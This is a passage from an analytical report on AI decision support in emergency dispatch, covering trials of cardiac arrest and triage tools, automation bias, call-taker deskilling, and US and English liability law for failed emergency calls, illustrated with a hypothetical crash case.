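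Even if the dispatchers were right about nearly every patient, obeying the alert might still have been the better policy. It would have meant about 28 needless responses for each extra arrest recognised, and many people would accept that to give someone whose heart has stopped a better chance. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that it would have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by only 2.7%. The needless responses would have mattered more if the doctors' vehicles were scarce, however, and recognising an arrest does not guarantee survival.

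The instructions made the problem harder because they gave dispatchers only two options, to ignore the alert or send everything. An alert that prompted the dispatcher to ask again about the patient's breathing would have taken a few seconds and might have caught some of the 54.

Alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to alarms because so many are false, may have contributed. But the alerted group averaged only about five alerts a day for the whole centre, too few to overwhelm dispatchers. Only about one of the five was right, so dispatchers may have seen too few true alerts to learn when to trust the system.

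Dispatchers also could not rely on the lack of an alert to rule out a cardiac arrest. The servers were too small for the workload, and 25% of calls went unprocessed. In the calls it did process, the model missed 15% of arrests, and the trial suppressed half of the alerts. Dispatchers would therefore have seen an alert in fewer than a third of all cardiac arrests. The researchers said the downtime was spread evenly enough not to bias the comparison, but a service that wanted staff to depend on such a tool would have to keep it running.

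The trial provides little evidence about automation bias. Measuring it would require knowing whether false alerts led dispatchers to send full responses they would not otherwise have sent, but the main analysis excluded the false alerts, and the published total of 1,519 combines both groups.

### Swedish dispatchers who mostly followed the advice

A later trial had a different result. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied two Swedish centres, Uppsala and Västmanland, between February 2021 and December 2024. The tool was meant for use when an ambulance became free and at least two low-priority patients were waiting.

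The trial worked as follows:

1. A nurse had already questioned each patient or caller and assigned a low priority.
2. The dispatcher selected the waiting patients on the screen and asked for a comparison.
3. In a random half of cases, the screen marked the patient with the highest predicted risk, in red if the model was confident and in orange if it was not.
4. The dispatcher discussed the patients with the nurses and chose one.

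The model used the nurses' notes, the answers to scripted questions and details such as the patient's age. The researchers counted a decision as correct if the ambulance went first to the patient with the worst vital signs, measured by a standard score called NEWS 2. Ties counted as correct.

| How the patient was chosen | Share of correct decisions |
|---|---|
| At random | 55.7% |
| By staff without the tool | 62.5% |
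| By staff with the tool | 68.3% |
| By always following the tool (estimate) | 72.2% |

Staff without the tool did only about seven points better than chance, and those with it did almost 13 points better. But the result is fragile. The odds ratio was 1.28, with a confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.63, and Spangler and colleagues found that even changing the random seed used to fill in missing data could make the result statistically insignificant. They also stopped early, after 1,245 of the planned 1,500 situations, because one of them needed to finish a doctoral thesis.

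Staff who saw the tool's recommendation chose the same patient in 80.9% of cases, an override rate of 19.1%. Staff who could not see it chose that patient in 54.0% of cases, so they disagreed with the tool in 46%. Seeing the recommendation therefore appears to have changed the choice in nearly six out of ten cases where staff would otherwise have disagreed, an influence that the override rate alone does not show.

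Overrides made the results worse on average. Staff overruled the tool about 126 times, and if they had followed it each time, about 26 more decisions would have been correct. Staff therefore corrected at most about 50 of the tool's roughly 183 errors.

That looks like automation bias, but the task was hard, and staff were often wrong without the tool too. A fairer test would compare staff who saw the tool's advice with staff who didn't, using only cases where the tool was wrong. The trial stored the recommendations it hid from some staff, so its data should allow this comparison.

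Some of the "wrong" overrides may also have been good decisions. NEWS 2 measures vital signs such as pulse, breathing and temperature, so someone with a broken hip may be in terrible pain and still have a low score. Compared with the dispatchers, the tool tended to favour patients with breathing difficulties or infections, who are likely to have abnormal vital signs, as well as elderly patients with general complaints. A nurse who put the patient with the broken hip first would count as mistaken, although many clinicians would agree with her.

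The tool's confidence signal had almost no effect on whether staff followed its recommendations. They followed 81.7% of the confident ones and 80.3% of the others, although the confident ones were right much more often (78.5% against 67.4%). If staff had followed every confident recommendation and used their own judgment for the rest, they would have been right in 71.8% of cases, almost as often as if they had always followed the tool. A service could therefore leave the uncertain cases to staff with very little loss of accuracy, provided they followed the confident recommendations.

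The Swedish staff followed the advice when the Danish staff seemingly did not, but the two tools were used very differently. The Copenhagen alert interrupted a call and called for a large response, and dispatchers were already good at the task it was meant to help with. The Swedish tool answered a question that the dispatcher had asked, and an ambulance was going to one of the patients in any case. Some staff may even have been too eager for its advice. More situations ended up in the group with the tool than in the group without it, and the researchers suspect that some dispatchers repeated the request when they got no recommendation.

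Staff with the tool also decided faster. The median time from requesting the comparison to sending an ambulance was 96 seconds, against 202 seconds without it. The tool may have settled easy cases quickly, or staff may have discussed the patients less. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the trial cannot separate the two explanations.

### What later research leaves out

*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026), a review of research published between January 2021 and August 2026, includes only these two randomised trials. Neither shows that AI advice saves lives. The reviewers had some concerns about bias in the Copenhagen trial and rated the risk of bias in the Swedish one as high.

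Most of the other 16 studies tested models on old records, where no dispatcher could accept or reject the advice. Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues also evaluated their AI model retrospectively in *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (2026). Such studies can show that software is more accurate than staff on average, but not what happens when staff use it.

Average accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most. In one study that Lee and colleagues describe, a model was right more often than call-centre specialists (60.8% against 47.6%) and over-triaged fewer patients, but it under-triaged 8.1% of patients, compared with 6.7% for the specialists. Staff at that centre would have good reason to check the model's advice most carefully when it recommended a lower priority than their own.

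Software is most useful as a second check when it makes different mistakes from the staff. In Copenhagen, according to Hildt, the model missed the same patients as the dispatchers, only fewer of them. A later analysis of a cardiac arrest model in live use, which Lee and colleagues also cite, linked its misses to language barriers, misleading descriptions and callers who said the patient was breathing normally, all of which would probably make a call difficult for a human too. When the caller's description is misleading, agreement between the dispatcher and the software is weak reassurance, because both rely on the same words.

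Override rates from everyday use are harder to find than rates from trials. The accounts of the newer American systems, including those in Seattle and San Diego, report figures such as call volumes and diversion rates, but not how often staff overrode the software and were right. The most recent override rate here, the Swedish figure of 19.1%, comes from a trial with a narrow group of patients.

Lee and colleagues recommend that services record the AI's output, any override and the final decision, so that someone can audit them. A service would also need to know what happened to the patient and check a sample of the recommendations that staff accepted. Reviewing only the overrides would miss automation bias, because those errors occur only when staff accept a recommendation.

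The reviewers also want dispatchers to keep the final decision and the power to override the software. That protects only callers whom a dispatcher can hear. If a filter diverts a call or a network fault blocks it, staff have no decision to override, so the override rate for these calls is zero however many are emergencies. An auditor who later finds a mistake in a recording can help future callers, but may be too late for the person who called. When someone in New Orleans tells the AI they are calling about a known crash, only they can overrule the filter in time, by staying on the line.

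## Whether automation erodes call-takers' skill

A call-taker has to be able to judge a call without the software's help, both to overrule it and to work on paper when it fails. Critics of automation worry that this ability will fade, which they usually call deskilling. But people use the word for four different changes, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Change | Evidence that would show it |
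|---|---|
| An experienced person loses a skill | The same person does worse without the software than before it arrived |
| A newcomer never gains the skill | People who trained with the software do worse without it than people with equal experience who trained without it |
| The job passes to someone with less training | Hiring and training records, plus a comparison of results on similar calls |
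| The rules forbid using a skill that remains | The same person does better when free to depart from the script |

These changes can happen separately. A service may replace nurses with lay call-takers who are all better at the job than they were a year ago. A nurse who has to follow a script exactly may still have excellent judgment, and more practice would not help her use it. The dispatchers who sent ambulances they thought unnecessary had not lost any skill, but they considered their protocol mandatory.

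None of the dispatch studies described here tested call-takers without software before it was introduced and then tested the same people without it after years of use. London's outages can't replace such a test because they show how a whole control room coped on paper, and a slow response could come from the number of calls or the missing map as easily as from lost skill.

### Swedish calls with and without a nurse

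Swedish call-takers need no medical background. They take a 14-week course, recertify every year and use written criteria to set priorities. In a difficult case they can ask for a nurse, who joins the call or advises by chat and then becomes responsible for the priority.

*A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers* (Torlén Wennlund, Kurland and colleagues, 2022) examined 25,025 calls from the first half of 2015, 1,302 of which involved a nurse. It compared each call's priority with the ambulance crew's assessment on arrival for the 23,503 calls where this was possible.

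| | Call-taker alone | With a nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Priority matched the crew's assessment | 50.7% | 41.5% |
| Over-triage, share of all calls | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| Under-triage, share of all calls | 22.9% | 32.0% |
| Sensitivity for the top priority | 54.6% | 29.6% |
| Specificity for the top priority | 67.3% | 84.8% |

The most serious misses, in which a patient with an urgent condition got the lowest priority, made up 1.4% of calls without a nurse and 3.8% of calls with one.

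The nurses' worse results are hard to interpret because the two groups of calls were not alike. The service had no rule about when to ask for a nurse, and call-takers presumably asked for one when they were unsure. The study also left out calls that ended without an ambulance, so it did not count cases in which a nurse correctly told someone to stay at home.

Much of the difference may come from how readily each group used the top priority. Call-takers working alone gave it to 42.5% of patients, and those with a nurse to 19.9%. A statistic called d′ (d-prime) measures how well someone tells urgent cases from others, separately from how cautious they are:

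d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. It comes to 0.56 for call-takers alone and 0.49 with a nurse, a gap that chance could easily explain. The two groups were about equally good, or equally poor, at recognising urgent patients, but the nurses needed more convincing before they sent an ambulance with lights and sirens. Whether that was a mistake depends on how much worse a miss is than a needless response.

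The study therefore does not support the assumption that a lay call-taker must be less accurate than a nurse. It cannot show how nurses would have handled the calls that call-takers kept, or whether either group was gaining or losing skill. It also had no group that worked without the written criteria.

### Clinicians using software in a British trial

*Computer assisted assessment and advice for "non-serious" 999 ambulance service callers* describes an older British trial in which clinicians used the software. Dale, Higgins and colleagues studied calls in London and the West Midlands in 1998 and 1999 that ordinary call-takers had already classed as non-serious. During some four-hour sessions, a nurse or paramedic then questioned the caller using a computerised decision-support system. In the other sessions, callers got the usual response. An ambulance set off for every caller in both groups,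 so the trial could test the clinicians' decisions without anyone going without help.

The clinicians assessed 635 callers and decided that 330 of them (52%) did not need an emergency ambulance. Thirty of the 330 were later admitted to hospital. In *Safety of telephone consultation for "non-serious" emergency ambulance service patients*, Dale, Williams and colleagues asked eight doctors, nurses and paramedics to review the cases, because admission does not prove that a patient needed an ambulance at once. A majority of the reviewers agreed with the decision in 231 of the 239 cases that had enough records. After a second review, a majority still wanted an ambulance within 14 minutes for only two patients, and did not think either patient's life would have been at risk without one.

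The researchers concluded from the transcripts that staff had made the right decision in both cases but entered the wrong one in the computer. This is convincing for an 83-year-old woman who had fallen, because the paramedic told her not to move her leg and said the crew would probably take her to hospital. It is less convincing for a feverish two-year-old. Her mother was told that an ambulance was on its way, but callers in the trial were told this whatever the clinician decided.

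The panel could not judge the other 91 cases, mostly because the patient had not seen a doctor afterwards or the records were missing. Two of the researchers had a financial interest in the company that trained the staff to use the software.

Nurses using the software were more likely than paramedics to decide against an ambulance, even after the researchers adjusted for call type and time of day (odds ratio 1.28, 95% confidence interval 1.12 to 1.47). This suggests that the software depended on its users' expertise, because their profession should have made little difference if the software had determined the answer. However, the nurses already used the system in their regular jobs, while the paramedics had learned it for the trial, so the gap may partly reflect familiarity with the software.

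The trial cannot show how much of the result was due to the software. That would have required a group of clinicians working without it and a group of lay call-takers working with it.

### What call-handlers did with the script

English services later gave triage software to staff with no clinical training. For *Ethnography and survey analysis of a computer decision support system* (2011), Pope, Turnbull and colleagues spent nearly 500 hours watching people use one such system in a 999 control room, a new phone line for urgent care and an out-of-hours GP service. NHS 111 later adopted the system.

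Contrary to some people's fears, the researchers found that the software had "up-skilled, rather than de-skilled" call-handlers in the 999 control room, because they now had to question callers at length, explain medical terms and give advice. Previously, they had taken an address and a few details and usually sent an ambulance. Using the software, one had to work out what was wrong with a 95-year-old woman from a caller who said only that she had had a "funny turn".

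That finding depends heavily on how much triage staff had done before, since people who had done little had little skill to lose. The GP service already had its own protocols, which staff liked. One call-handler there found the new system less stressful because call-takers no longer made the final decision. That benefits the call-handler, but people who no longer make decisions also get less practice at making them.

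In all three places, the software needed support from people with expertise. *Using computer decision support systems in NHS emergency and urgent care* (Pope, Halford and colleagues, 2013) reports that the developers tried to make it handle complex and unusual cases, but this didn't work. The ambulance service created the post of clinical supervisor, usually filled by a nurse or paramedic, to advise call-handlers and approve departures from the script. A senior manager valued the call-handlers partly because they cost considerably less than nurses or doctors. The job had therefore passed to people with less training, but the service still had to pay for clinicians to support them.

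Call-handlers also relied on their experience, and managers tolerated this. One sent an ambulance to an anxious elderly woman who had trouble speaking and hearing, although the software had not recommended it. Another was advising the parents of a baby who was having a fit. She remembered guidance about cooling the child that the service had since dropped, and gave them a milder version. Her colleagues thought she had handled the call well. Experienced staff's knowledge can be out of date, so some forgetting may be useful.

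The study's evidence on skill is mostly observation and self-assessment at one point in time. In the survey, emergency (999) call-handlers rated their skill at questioning callers at 7.0 out of 10, lower than their communication (8.5) or their control of the call (8.3). Questioning is the skill the call about Oscar Keenan needed most, so the lower rating is a little worrying. But nobody tested whether the ratings were accurate or whether they had changed.

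Self-assessment is even less informative for newcomers. Recruits on the urgent-care line did not worry about deskilling, because they had never done the job any other way. They may have been right not to worry, but they could not have known whether they lacked a skill that earlier staff had learned.

Trained clinicians can also have skills that their service does not use. *Variation in the delivery of telephone advice by emergency medical services*, a study of three English services, found that the services differed in what they allowed their telephone clinicians to do. Very high and very low workloads also affected how much the clinicians used their skills.

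### Doctors working without their AI

The most direct evidence that people can lose a skill to AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. A Polish study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared examinations that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network reports a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall.

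Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him, and he suspected that over-reliance on the AI was part of the cause. The study was observational, though, and something else may have changed at the same time. Sánchez (2026) reviewed work on AI and clinical reasoning in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of skill loss only in this study, and considered it too weak to show how large or lasting the effect is.

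A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no clear loss of skill. It covered 5,013 examinations by 13 Norwegian doctors, done before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

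| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more growths with AI, but almost none of the gain remained after the AI was removed, once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). This warning is more relevant to newcomers to dispatch than the Polish result, because a trainee who performs well with software may not have learned to perform well alone.

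The Norwegian trial does not rule out deskilling either. The confidence interval for each group includes a fall of about five percentage points, not much less than the fall found in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase.

The two studies also differ in when they measured doctors' unaided work. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Even if they are right, the recovery may come too late in an emergency control room, where staff who used dispatch software an hour earlier have to manage without it as soon as it crashes. Their situation is closer to that of the Polish doctors.

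Colonoscopy AI is only loosely comparable to dispatch software. It helps a specialist notice something on a screen, so its closest equivalent is a tool like the Copenhagen cardiac arrest alert. A triage script, by contrast, chooses the questions and turns the answers into a priority, often for someone who never learned to do either. Lay call-takers don't have a nurse's judgment to lose, but they may lose the ability to take an address without a database or keep track of several incidents on paper. Dispatchers may be at greater risk of losing skills than call-takers, because software can do work that relied on their knowledge of the area and the crews.

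### When software takes the easy calls

Voice agents and call filters can also affect skill by taking routine calls away from call-takers. The effect depends largely on what the service does with the time saved. For example, if ten call-takers share 500 calls a day and software takes the 300 routine ones, they are left with 200 difficult calls.

| | Routine calls per person | Difficult calls per person |
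|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 | 20 |
| After, with ten call-takers | 0 | 20 |
| After, with four call-takers | 0 | 50 |

If the service keeps all ten call-takers, each handles as many difficult calls as before, with more time to recover between them. If it cuts the team to four, each person still takes 50 calls a day, but all of them are difficult. A real service would probably not cut so deeply, because difficult calls take longer, but a staff shortage could have the same effect.

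Call-takers need time to recover from distressing calls. One call-handler in Pope and colleagues' study had to leave the control room to cry after a call about an unresponsive three-year-old. In *The recruitment, retention and development of an integrated urgent care telephone triage*, a survey of 48 staff at an English 111 service and its clinical hub, 67% said their work was stressful, particularly the volume and intensity of calls. Removing routine calls reduces the volume but may make the work more intense.

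However, *A qualitative study of employees’ opinions on establishing a generic call-centre* cites research that linked more complex tasks to lower stress among call-centre workers. That may be because complex work is more interesting, or because people with complex jobs have more control over them. The finding may not hold for someone who takes one cardiac arrest call after another.

Losing routine calls could be a problem for trainees even if staffing stays the same. In the example, a trainee who needs 1,000 calls to become competent would take 20 shifts to handle them before the change and 50 shifts after it. Routine calls let a beginner practise confirming an address, typing while listening and controlling a conversation when a mistake does little harm. Trainees probably also learn from them what an ordinary caller sounds like, which helps them notice when something is wrong. But they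 would not learn to recognise agonal breathing from calls about towed cars, so part of the lost practice may not be worth much.

### Drills, rotation and feedback

To practise their judgment, call-takers would have to decide how urgent a call is before they see the software's answer. Paper drills like London's, done without the software, test whether the backup works, but they do not necessarily maintain judgment, because the card index supplies the same questions as the computer.

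The training in the British trial is a usable model. Paramedics had at least 14 hours of role play, and all the clinicians then took simulated calls from an actor in a 90-minute assessment. The trial did not compare them with untrained staff, so it shows that such training is practical but not that it works. Sweden's annual recertification is also practical but unproven, and call-takers and crews there still disagree about half of all priorities.

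Rotating call-takers between lines could keep them handling both routine and urgent calls. The ambulance service that Pope and colleagues studied trained some staff for both its 999 and urgent-care lines, mainly so that managers could move them to wherever calls were waiting. One of the software's developers thought the two jobs suited different people, because 999 work demands quick decisions and urgent-care calls demand patience. The two groups gave similar survey answers. The study did not measure whether rotation improved performance.

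A service that uses a voice agent could also send a random tenth of routine calls to trainees. This would preserve some easy calls for practice and show how many emergencies arrive on the non-emergency line.

At the out-of-hours GP service, call-handlers heard about an audit only if they had failed it, and some did not know whether they had been audited. The 999 service had about six trainers and auditors and gave regular feedback. But most audits check how well a call-taker uses the software, so a call-taker could pass them while losing the ability to work without it.

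A service could test these remedies fairly cheaply by having call-takers handle simulated calls without software, giving a random half of them monthly unaided practice, and repeating the test with new calls six months later. If the share of correct priorities stayed at 90% in one group and fell to 80% in the other, detecting the difference would usually take about 200 test calls per group, or somewhat more because each person would handle several calls. A test of this size is feasible, since the Swedish experiment that compared two dispatch protocols used 53 call-takers and almost 1,300 simulated calls.

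## Who can be held liable in court

Someone who sues over a failed emergency call usually has to show that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care and that the defendant's carelessness caused the harm. Even if the error was obvious, the claim can fail because the law recognises no duty or because the victim would probably have died anyway.

In a hypothetical case, a caller reports a crash on Mill Road. The call-taker follows a licensed triage script that does not prompt her to ask whether anyone else is hurt, and she sends an ambulance for one injured driver. Four minutes later, while every call-taker is busy, a passing motorist dials 911. A voice agent asks whether she is calling about the crash on Mill Road. She says yes, and it tells her that help is on the way and she may hang up. She has seen a motorcyclist lying at the bottom of an embankment, but assumes the crew will find him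 and drives on. The crew takes the driver to the hospital without noticing the motorcyclist, who bleeds to death.

His family could consider suing the call-taker, the county that runs the answering centre, the company that sold the voice agent, the owner of the triage script and the phone carrier.

### The county and its call-taker

In the United States, people cannot sue a government for negligence unless it consents, a rule called governmental immunity. Most states have consented to some kinds of claim, but many courts also apply the public duty doctrine. Under this doctrine, police, fire and ambulance services owe their duties to the public as a whole, so an individual cannot claim damages when they perform badly. The main exception is when the government has a "special relationship" with the victim.

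The New York Court of Appeals' *De Long v. County of Erie* (1983) gives an example of such a relationship. In October 1976, Amalia De Long dialled 911 because a burglar was trying to break into her house in Kenmore, a village next to Buffalo. The call lasted 14 seconds. The county's call-taker told her "Okay, right away", but wrote down 219 Victoria instead of 319 and assumed she meant Victoria Avenue in Buffalo rather than Victoria Boulevard in Kenmore, where she lived.

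Officers reported that the numbers on the avenue stopped at 195. The dispatcher should then have alerted a supervisor or the call-taker, who would have replayed the recording or checked a street directory. Instead, he assumed the call was fake and cleared it. About 13 minutes after her call, De Long ran out of her house with fatal stab wounds.

A jury awarded $800,000, split equally between the city and the county. The court upheld the verdict, relying heavily on the promise of help. De Long lived about 1,300 feet from a police station and the burglar had not yet reached her, so the promise may have persuaded her to stay in the house.

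The same court set out the full test in *Laratro v City of New York* (2006), quoting an earlier case. A special relationship requires that:

1. the government took on a duty to act for the injured person, through promises or actions;
2. its agents knew that doing nothing could lead to harm;
3. its agents had direct contact with the injured person;
4. the injured person justifiably relied on what the government had undertaken to do.

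Richard Laratro had a stroke at his desk, and a colleague called 911. The operator allegedly reported him as merely "sick", and the ambulance took 35 minutes. Laratro suffered brain damage, but he lost his lawsuit because he had not spoken to the operator or relied on anything the operator said. The court accepts a call by someone else only when the caller is acting for immediate family, so a stroke patient whose wife makes the call may have a claim.

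The motorcyclist's family would lose against the county under this test because he never spoke to anyone at the centre and the motorist was a stranger to him. A filter for duplicate crash reports mostly handles calls from bystanders, which create no special relationship in New York, so the doctrine protects the county in most of the cases where such a filter could lead to a death.

A relative's call would be a harder case. A court could easily treat the voice agent's promise as the county's, because the county chose the agent and put it on its own line. But if no human heard the call, it is less clear how the county's agents could have "known" that inaction would lead to harm.

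Unlike New York, some states, including Illinois, have abandoned the public duty doctrine, but statutes often protect 911 services in its place. These statutes commonly bar claims for ordinary negligence but allow them for gross negligence or deliberate misconduct. The call-taker in the invented case followed her script and never heard the second call, so a claim against her personally would be very weak.

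The county's managers might be more likely to be held liable if they had known of earlier near misses and kept the agent running anyway. But a standard that depends partly on what managers knew can also protect an agency that never audits its diverted calls, because it has no record of a known danger. A court could decide that failing to check was itself reckless, though a family could not count on that.

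### Phone carriers and AI vendors

The carrier in the hypothetical case connected the call properly, so the family has no complaint against it. If the carrier had supplied a wrong location and the software had matched a call about a different crash to Mill Road, the carrier would rely on its own legal protection. Regulators have fined or settled with phone companies over lost calls, but those payments did not compensate callers.

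The *Wireless Communications and Public Safety Act of 1999*, which Congress has since amended, sets the federal rule. It gives a mobile carrier or internet phone company at least as much protection from liability in each state as the local landline company has there, whether that comes from a statute, a court decision or the landline company's filed terms of service. Carriers' immunity can therefore vary by state. The Act also gives answering centres the same protection for mobile and internet 911 calls as they have for landline calls. U.S. Congress (2012) extended these protections to Next Generation 911, the internet-based replacement for the old emergency network.

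Both clauses also mention "vendors", so the company that sold the voice agent could argue that it is protected as a vendor to the answering centre. But the clause protects the centre, its employees and its vendors "respectively", which most naturally means that a vendor gets the protection vendors already had on landline calls, not the centre's. On that reading, if the state gave vendors no protection, the federal rule adds none.

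The company could also claim to be an emergency communications provider itself, with the same protection as a phone company. The Act includes businesses that volunteer for that role if the local or state 911 authority specifically authorises them. But it defines the service as providing emergency information to an answering centre, and in this case the agent's words led the caller to hang up before she could provide any.

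The clause protecting answering centres and their vendors covers matters related to "9–1–1 communications". Most voice agents answer non-emergency lines, and a call to an ordinary ten-digit number may not count as a 9–1–1 communication, so the clause may not protect their vendors.

State law can settle the question more directly. Texas, for example, protects developers of software used in providing 911 service from liability unless they are grossly negligent, reckless or guilty of intentional misconduct. That protection would probably extend to the developer of a voice agent that answers 911 calls. In a state whose statute mentions only public employees and phone companies, an AI vendor would have to persuade a court that the statute covers it too.

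Even without immunity, the vendor would have defences. It could argue that the county chose the matching radius and approved the words "help is on the way". It could also argue that software is not a product, to avoid product liability, which can make a manufacturer pay for a defect without proof of carelessness.

The owner of the triage script could make that argument more strongly, since American courts have been reluctant to treat published information as a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher of a mushroom guide liable after readers ate poisonous mushrooms, although it suggested that software might be treated differently if it fails to do its job. The family would also have to show that the missing question mattered, which depends on whether the first caller had seen the motorcyclist.

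### Who pays under the contract

A contract between the county and the vendor cannot normally take away the family's right to sue, but it can determine who pays. Software contracts often contain an indemnity, in which one party promises to cover claims against the other, and a cap on how much that party will pay.

Suppose a vendor has agreed to indemnify a county for up to one year's fees. San Diego's agent costs $150,000 a year. If a court ordered a county paying the same fee to pay $5 million, the vendor would cover $150,000 and the county would have to pay the remaining $4.85 million.

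The county can also promise to cover the vendor for claims arising from the county's own choice of settings. The family could then sue the vendor, which has no immunity, and the vendor could recover the money from the county. The county would be paying for a claim that the family could not have won against it directly. Whether such a promise is enforceable depends on state law, which a county's lawyers would do well to check before signing.

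An indemnity also protects a county only to the extent that the vendor can pay. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, lists a bankruptcy case involving Character.AI, a chatbot company that families had sued. A county can reduce this risk by requiring the vendor to carry insurance. It can also require the vendor to keep recordings and logs, because without them neither side may be able to prove what happened.

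### What plaintiffs have alleged so far

Moen's survey, published by an app company, found that no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury as of October 25, 2026. It covers consumer chatbots, not dispatch software. The one substantive ruling it identifies, from May 2025, allowed claims against Character.AI to proceed without deciding whether the company was liable.

The closest case involving a crisis line concerns the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, a separate service from 911. According to WPXI's *Lawsuit accuses 988 Lifeline, care providers of systemic failures* (2026), the widow of Anthony Zoroya alleges that he contacted the line in December 2024, answered an automated system's prompts and then reached a trained counsellor. She alleges that nobody followed up or arranged a welfare check after he stopped responding. He was found dead the next day.

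Nicol (2026), in *Allegheny County, PA, Firefighter Found Dead*, calls the system an AI chatbot, while WPXI describes only an automated system with prompts, which could be a fixed questionnaire. Either way, part of the alleged failure came after a human took over, so the suit may not settle much about automation even if the family wins.

Other recent suits blame staff:

- A Cincinnati mother alleges that 911 employees misclassified a call and caused an unnecessary response with lights and sirens, according to Lyons (2026), in *Lawsuit alleges Cincinnati 911 failures led to death of man*. A police officer hit and killed her son. If she is right, over-triage killed someone who had nothing to do with the call.
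- EMS1's *N.M. 911 authority named in lawsuit over veteran's suicide* (2026) describes a claim that New Mexico dispatchers did not escalate their response when a second report came in, after officers had cancelled the fire and medical crews. This resembles the invented case, except that the second report reached the dispatchers.

The dispatchers' union in Onondaga County, New York, has sued over an AI tool that answers some non-emergency calls, arguing that state law prohibits transferring government employees' work to AI software (Police1, *N.Y. dispatcher union sues*, 2026). That argument can succeed even if nobody has been injured, so a lawsuit based on an employment rule could end the use of a voice agent sooner than a negligence claim would.

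All of these are allegations, and none of the accounts reports a finding that AI dispatch software caused a death.

### Whether immunity is justified

In *Laratro*, the Court of Appeals defended immunity on the grounds that paying damages for every failure would cost municipalities too much, and that the threat of lawsuits could deter or paralyse useful work, leaving the public less protected. The court kept to this approach in 2022 in *Maldovan v. County of Erie*, when it rejected a claim that several agencies' failures had contributed to a killing.

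This argument is stronger for call filters. A family can identify a caller whom the filter turned away, but a heart attack patient who reached a call-taker sooner because of the filter will never know it. If courts consider only the people a filter harms, a county could switch it off to avoid lawsuits, and more people could die waiting for a call-taker.

The dispute depends on how often a diverted call leads to a damages award. In a hypothetical example, a filter saves 2 minutes 40 seconds of staff time per diverted call, or about $1.78 at $40 an hour. If one diverted call in ten million leads to a $5 million award, liability costs 50 cents a call and the filter still pays for itself. At one in a million, liability costs $5 a call, and only the benefit to other callers could justify the filter. No service has published an error rate precise enough to tell these cases apart.

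Immunity leaves the $5 million loss with the victim's family, while the county keeps the savings and the vendor keeps its fees. It also weakens the incentive to find errors that already tend to go unnoticed.

The case for immunity is strongest for a call-taker who has seconds to decide. Even in *De Long*, the court said it must allow for some mistakes in demanding circumstances. A vendor that writes "you may hang up" into its software has months to test the phrase and can buy insurance against errors. The vendor would pass some of the cost on to counties, but spreading the cost of errors over millions of calls seems fairer than leaving one family to bear it.

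### England and the accepted call

English law gives emergency services no general immunity from negligence claims, but it usually requires people only to avoid making matters worse, not to help. A fire brigade that gets lost on the way to a fire is therefore not liable for arriving late. Williams, writing on claims against ambulance services, observes that it had seemed unlikely that they had a duty to help either.

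That changed with the Court of Appeal's decision in *Kent v. Griffiths & Ors* (2000). A doctor rang 999 at 16:25 for a woman having an asthma attack and asked for an ambulance immediately. The control room replied "okay doctor". In two later calls, it said the ambulance was 7 or 8 minutes away, then a couple of minutes away. The ambulance took 34 minutes to travel 6.5 miles and arrived at 17:05, and a crew member falsified the arrival time. The patient had stopped breathing and suffered brain damage. The trial judge awarded her £362,377.

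The Court of Appeal held that accepting the call had created a duty of care. It treated the ambulance service as part of the health service, with duties like those of a hospital. The caller's relationship to the patient did not matter, so in England the ambulance service would have owed Laratro a duty of care.

The court stressed that an ambulance had been available and that no other patient needed it. It said different considerations could apply if a service lacked ambulances or crews, and it was reluctant to call a service negligent for misjudging which of several injured people to take first. Many delays today come from shortages and competing calls, which makes them harder to sue over.

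In an English version of the invented case, the service accepted a call for the driver, not for the motorcyclist. The motorcyclist's family would probably have a stronger claim under a principle that the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024). If a service knows or should know that someone needs help, and its own conduct has deterred another rescuer, it must take reasonable steps to help that person.

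Tindall's widow lost on the facts. A driver named Kendall had skidded on black ice and tried to warn other motorists until he rang the police. He left by ambulance after they arrived. The officers then removed their warning sign and drove away, and about 20 minutes later Malcolm Tindall died in a collision on the same ice. The police had no reason to know that Kendall had been acting as a rescuer, so they owed no duty to replace him.

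The motorcyclist's family has a better argument on that point, because the service designed its agent to let callers hang up and could foresee that some would then drive on. The family would still have to show that the service should have known somebody else might be hurt. It would also need evidence that the motorist would have stopped to help or kept ringing if the service had not answered, because English courts decide whether a service made matters worse by comparing what happened with what would have happened without its response.

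The words a service uses can also decide a case. The judgments describe these outcomes:

| Case | Who contacted the service | What the service told them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *De Long* (New York) | The victim | Help would come "right away" | Family won |
| *Laratro* (New York) | A colleague | An ambulance would come as soon as possible | Patient lost |
| *Kent* (England) | A doctor and the patient's husband | The ambulance was minutes away | Patient won |
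| *Michael* (England and Wales) | The victim | The call would go to the local police force | Family lost |
| *Darnley* (England) | The patient, at a hospital | The wait would be four to five hours | Patient won on duty of care |

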